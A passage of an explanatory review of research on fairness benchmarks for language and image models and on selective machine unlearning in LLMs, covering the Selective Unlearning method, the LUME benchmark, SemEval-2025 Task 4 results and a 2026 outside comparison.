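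The test favours the Wikipedia version, because that version finds its passages with the same kinds of question that the team used to create the correct answers. By the team's own measure, the Wikipedia version also left less diversity than the original prompt did, although Wan and colleagues write that their method preserves it. In practice, it mostly overrides the request for diversity. That is reasonable for the Founding Fathers, but a user who wanted a deliberately diverse reimagining would not get one.

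### Facts, fairness and the right target

A model therefore has to recognise when accuracy matters and when equal treatment does. In the published version of their study, *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), Huang and colleagues distinguish factual questions from normative ones, which concern how people ought to be treated. Asking which group has the highest crime rate is factual, but asking which of four shoppers is most likely to have stolen something is normative in their sense, because a statistic about a group should not decide how someone treats an individual. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) similarly distinguishes fact-based from value-based tests, and warns that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire when a model needs to recognise differences between groups.

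The benchmark, Fact-or-Fair, uses 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, education and health. Each statistic is paired with a factual query about which group ranks highest or lowest, and with normative queries that describe everyday situations in which the model should favour no group. For language models, some of these situations include a cue that encourages stereotyping, such as the statistic itself or a news story about one member of a group. Huang and colleagues tested six language models and four image models.

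They also proved that accuracy limits how evenly answers can be spread. If a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and each has $k$ possible groups, then the evenness score $S_E$, which runs from 0 to 1, satisfies

$$S_E \le -\frac{a\log a+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}}{\log k}$$

With two groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 for fairness. This limit applies only within one set of questions, so a model can still be accurate on factual questions and even-handed on normative ones. GPT-4o came close to this for gender, with 95.56% accuracy on the factual questions and a fairness score of 98.39 out of 100 on the normative ones. Its accuracy on race was only 54.62%.

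Image models did little better than chance on factual questions. DALLE-3, the most accurate, was right 58.40% of the time for gender and 30.33% for race, compared with 50% and 25% for random guessing. The models were asked, for example, for a portrait of a person "representing" the highest unemployment rate, a task that suits them poorly because a picture of one person cannot show a statistic.

People can accept this distinction and still disagree about what a fair set of pictures would look like. Wan and Chang want men and women to be equally likely to be shown in every job, while someone else might want pictures to reflect the actual workforce. Women made up 30% of the CEOs in the paired test. That share is biased by the first standard but close to women's real share of US chief executives.

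A reliable standard for historical scenes may not exist. *Synthetic History* (2025) could not establish one across broad periods and everyday activities, and used a language model's estimates as a rough guide. DoFaiR avoids part of this problem by naming specific events and groups, but its labels still depend on what Wikipedia records and on FairFace's seven racial categories.

A model can also score perfectly on some of these measures with results that few people would call fair. A model that drew a man for every prompt would get a perfect fairness score on Fact-or-Fair. Huang and colleagues defend this by arguing that such a model does not link either gender to any particular trait. The same model would get a perfect overall Stereotype Score in the paired test, because its male CEOs and male assistants would cancel out.

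## How does Selective Unlearning work, and how well has it held up?

Selective Unlearning (SU) is Wan's method for making a model forget only chosen tokens. In its first tests, SU removed nearly all of the unwanted text, but on news articles the model also lost most of what it was meant to keep. A 2026 comparison by other researchers supports choosing tokens, but suggests that the loss function SU applies to them limits its results.

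### Why forgetting every token damages a model

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should forget, and the retain set contains text on which it should perform as well as before. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that performs like one trained without the forget set.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss is

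$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. Ordinary training lowers this loss, which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set.

One problem is that the loss has no maximum. Cutting a token's probability from 50% to 1% raises its loss from 0.7 to 4.6, and cutting it to 0.01% raises the loss to 9.2. Training can keep raising the loss long after the model has stopped producing the text, until the model answers every prompt with nonsense.

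The other problem is that the loss covers every token. A biography contains a few names and dates among many words like "that" and "she". If training makes those common words less likely too, the model may write worse on every subject. A common fix is to run gradient descent (ordinary training) on the retain set at the same time.

### How SU chooses tokens

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, kept this repair but narrowed the forgetting. SU, which Wan developed during the Amazon AGI internship, works as follows:

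1. Train one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set alone.
2. For each token in the forget set, compare the probabilities $p^1$ and $p^2$ that the two assistants give it.
3. Select the token if $|p^1 - p^2| > \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed threshold.
4. Add the two tokens on either side of each selected token, so that the model forgets the whole phrase.
5. Use gradient ascent on these tokens and gradient descent on the retain set.

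If only the assistant model trained on the forget set can predict a token, the token probably carries information found only in that set. Both assistant models can predict common words.

Wan and colleagues tried two kinds of assistant. One was a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, an LLM, and the other was an n-gram model, which predicts a token from how often short sequences occur in its training text. The n-gram models need very few computing resources, and the largest took up about 20 megabytes.

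The paper illustrates the method with a question about the "awards that Takashi Nakamura was honored with". The probabilities below are invented, each word counts as one token, and the threshold is 0.9, one of the values used in the experiments.

| Token | All data | Retain set only | Difference | Selected | In the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awards | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | no | no |
| that | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | no | yes |
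| Takashi | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | no | yes |
| Nakamura | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| was | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | no | no |
| honored | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | no | no |
| with | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | no | no |

A difference above 0.9 requires one assistant to give a token a probability above 0.9 and the other to give it a probability below 0.1. "Nakamura" passes because it nearly always follows "Takashi" in the forget set. "Takashi" fails because even the first assistant cannot predict which author the question will name. The five-token window helps with tokens like "Takashi" that miss the threshold.

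The last column follows the algorithm as printed, which goes through the text from left to right. At "Nakamura" it adds five tokens to the list for forgetting, from "that" to "honored". It then reaches "was" and "honored" in turn and removes each one, because they are on the list but not selected. "Takashi" and "that" stay on the list because the algorithm has already passed them.

So the window mostly extends backwards and brings "that" back into the loss, even though the paper uses "that" as an example of a word SU excludes. This reading is based on the published pseudocode, and the code used in the experiments may work differently.

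### The first tests

Wan and colleagues tested SU on two existing benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors, and the model had to forget a tenth of them. MUSE-News uses BBC articles published since August 2023.

They compared SU with six older methods, all variants of gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and is less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the model. They tested each of the two alone, with gradient descent on the retain set, and with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original predictions.

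The table gives the results on MUSE-News. Each score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's words overlap with the correct text. Scores should be low in the first two columns and high in the last.

| Method | Exact wording, forget set | Facts, forget set | Facts, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent + descent | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
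| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO + KL | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| NPO + descent | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| SU, n-gram assistants | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| SU, LLM assistants | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The fairest comparison is with gradient ascent plus descent, because SU is the same method applied to fewer tokens. SU forgot about as much and retained slightly more, with retention scores of 0.20 or 0.19 against 0.17. The paper gives one figure per method and no measure of variation between runs, so the advantage could be partly chance.

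Among the methods that did forget the targeted facts, SU retained the most knowledge, but even its n-gram version lost almost two thirds of the original retain score. Wan and colleagues write that both versions of SU retained more knowledge than the baselines, but three baselines had higher retain scores, from 0.25 to 0.30. Those three still had more than half of their original score on the facts they were supposed to forget.

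The results on general knowledge are also discouraging. After unlearning on MUSE-News, the n-gram version scored 0.26 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 0.21 for gradient ascent plus descent and 0.19 for the LLM version. Guessing would score about 0.25, since each question has four options. The paper gives no MMLU score from before unlearning, so it is hard to say how much general knowledge SU destroyed.

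On TOFU, every method made the model forget the target data almost completely, so the methods differ mainly in what they preserved. The scores here measure how likely the model considers a correct answer compared with a wrong one. On the retain set, SU with LLM assistants scored 0.48, as did NPO plus descent, and the n-gram version scored 0.44. On real authors and general facts, gradient ascent plus descent scored highest, at 0.75 and 0.73, while the n-gram version scored 0.72 and 0.62. Before unlearning, the model had scored only 0.55 on both. It is unlikely to have learned about real authors by forgetting fictional ones, so this measure is a poor guide to how much knowledge survived.

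The TOFU result for the LLM assistants is also hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues compared an assistant trained on all the data with one trained on the forget set alone, and selected tokens where the difference was *below* 0.9. Taken literally, this rule would select nearly every token, since both assistants were trained on the forget set. But the scores differ from those of gradient ascent plus descent, so the experiment may have used another measure of difference. The paper mentions logits, the raw values that a model turns into probabilities, as an alternative.

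Another problem is that some of the sample answers are gibberish. Asked for a party's share in a German opinion poll, a fact from the forget set, the n-gram version answered "7" and then repeated "said" and a fragment of web code. Asked for the name of an author in the forget set, it produced a string of the letter s. A model that had never seen the forget set would probably guess or say that it did not know. Gibberish also reveals that information has been removed, which could matter if the aim is to protect someone's privacy.

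Wan and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. They lacked the resources to test larger models, and training with the assistants takes more computation, though the finished model runs without them.

### LUME and the SemEval competition

Wan also helped to build a broader test of unlearning, as the second of nine authors of both the LUME benchmark and the report on the competition that used it. LUME has 1,387 documents, split about evenly between forgetting and retaining, in three tasks:

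- **Invented stories:** 393 very short works of fiction written by an LLM, standing in for copyrighted text.
- **Invented biographies:** 405 lives of fictional people, with details such as phone and social security numbers.
- **Real biographies:** 589 texts from Wikipedia.

The stories are invented because a model that has to forget *Harry Potter* may also have learned the plot from Wikipedia or social media, and a test cannot easily separate that knowledge from what the model learned from the books. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained two versions of the open model OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, to memorise all the documents. They then tried gradient ascent, gradient ascent plus descent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO. None of these methods removed the forget set while preserving the retain set.

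For the competition, described by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, the organisers had to keep the final test documents private. A team that had them could simply train a fresh model on the retain set. Teams therefore sent in code, and the organisers ran it. The final score was the average of three parts:

$$\text{Final} = \frac{T + M + U}{3}, \qquad M = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

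$T$ combines 12 measures of whether the model completes passages and answers questions as it should, on both the forget and retain sets. $U$ is accuracy on MMLU. $M$ comes from a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss to guess whether a text was in its training data. $M$ reaches its top value of 1 when the attack does no better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.

This third part detects models that don't reproduce a text but still carry traces of it. ZJUKLAB, the runner-up on the 7B model, had a higher $T$ than the winner (0.944 against 0.827). But its $M$ was only 0.048, so the attack could still identify almost perfectly which texts the model had seen, and ZJUKLAB's final score was 0.487.

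The competition drew over 100 submissions from 24 teams. AILS-NTUA won on both models, scoring 0.706 on the 7B and 0.688 on the 1B. It used gradient ascent and descent on small batches of the forget set, mixed with a larger share of retained text, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Unlearning lowered its model's MMLU accuracy from 0.494 to 0.443, and the model produced garbage in response to some prompts. Another team, SHA256, scored 0.711 on the 7B model, but the organisers disqualified that entry because its MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275. Ramakrishna and colleagues conclude that the problem remains open.

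In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the second-placed team argues that membership attacks and word overlap are not enough to establish that a model has forgotten something. The two measures of SU's forgetting on MUSE-News and the one on TOFU all rely on word overlap. Wan and colleagues did not report results for SU on LUME, so its performance against a membership attack is unknown.

### An outside test

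In June 2026, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion of the Swiss university EPFL compared SU with other token-based methods, including their own, in *Learning What to Forget*. They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. They asked each forget-set question in several wordings, with and without related examples before it, and counted the most revealing answer. An LLM graded the answers by meaning, which makes this a harder test than word overlap with a single answer.

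The team's main score, unlearning quality, is the percentage fall in the grade on the forget set minus the percentage fall on the retain set, with a minimum of zero. SU with n-gram assistants scored 39.7, because the grade fell by 55.4% on the forget set and 15.8% on the retain set (both figures are rounded). With LLM assistants, SU scored 27.2, because the grade fell less on both sets. The team's own method, ATWU, scored 78.1. It needs no assistants, because it learns during unlearning which tokens the model can forget without harming its performance on the retain set.

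Yüce and colleagues also varied the loss. Gradient ascent amounts to minimising $\log p$ for each token, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A saturated loss minimises this instead:

$$p^{\beta}\log p$$

With $\beta = 1$, for example, this expression is lowest when $p$ is about 0.37 and rises back towards 0 as $p$ shrinks further. Training therefore stops pushing a token's probability down once it is low enough, at a point determined by $\beta$.

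The table combines their results for the two losses. The perfect labels mark the tokens that actually contain the answer.

| Tokens to forget | Plain loss | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| SU, LLM assistants | 27.2 | not tested |
| SU, n-gram assistants | 39.7 | not tested |
| ATWU's learned choice | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Perfect labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

(ATWU reaches 78.1 with a further change, which adjusts the saturation for each token.)

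These results support Wan's central idea. With the plain loss, the n-gram version of SU did much better than forgetting every token. With the saturated loss, perfect labels more than doubled the score. But perfect labels did no better than SU's n-gram choice when both used the plain loss, so SU was limited more by its loss than by its choice of tokens, and a more accurate choice would probably not have helped much. The obvious next experiment is to combine SU's token choice with a saturated loss.

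A better loss can also make up for a lack of token selection. NPO, one of the older methods in SU's original tests, treats every token alike, yet it scored 54.6 here, well ahead of both versions of SU.

The exact ranking is uncertain. Yüce and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and although they say they tuned every method, their list of chosen settings leaves out SU. Each final evaluation was a single run, so small gaps, such as 39.5 against 39.7, are not meaningful. The grader seems fairly reliable, as it agreed with human labels on about 96% of a sample of 440 answers. ATWU's lead over SU is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but its size could change with other models or settings.

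### Other ways to choose tokens

Several newer methods keep the idea of selective forgetting but drop the assistant models. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After "one of", the word "the" is easy to predict, so its entropy is low. A person's name could be one of many, so its entropy is higher. Their method weights each token's forgetting loss by its entropy $H_i$:

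$$w_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

The weights add up to $n$, the number of tokens, so the method redistributes the forgetting without changing the total weight. On the largest TOFU task, with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, only this method and NPO produced models that a statistical test could not distinguish from ones retrained without the forget set. Koh and colleagues did not compare their method with SU, but in the EPFL test it scored 39.4, practically the same as SU with n-gram assistants, and both used the same plain loss.

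In *Selective Span-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yoon, Kim and Song (2026) select whole phrases. They find important tokens by comparing how the forget and retain sets would each change the model. They then have the model generate text around those tokens, and use the stretches it produces consistently to decide where each phrase begins and ends. This addresses the same difficulty as SU's five-token window, but the phrases can vary in length. On two benchmarks, they report that their method forgets about as much as earlier methods and preserves other knowledge better.

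*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) says it shares SU's motivation but criticizes SU's reliance on extra models. Its own method hides tokens and uses the model's uncertainty to find the ones that matter.
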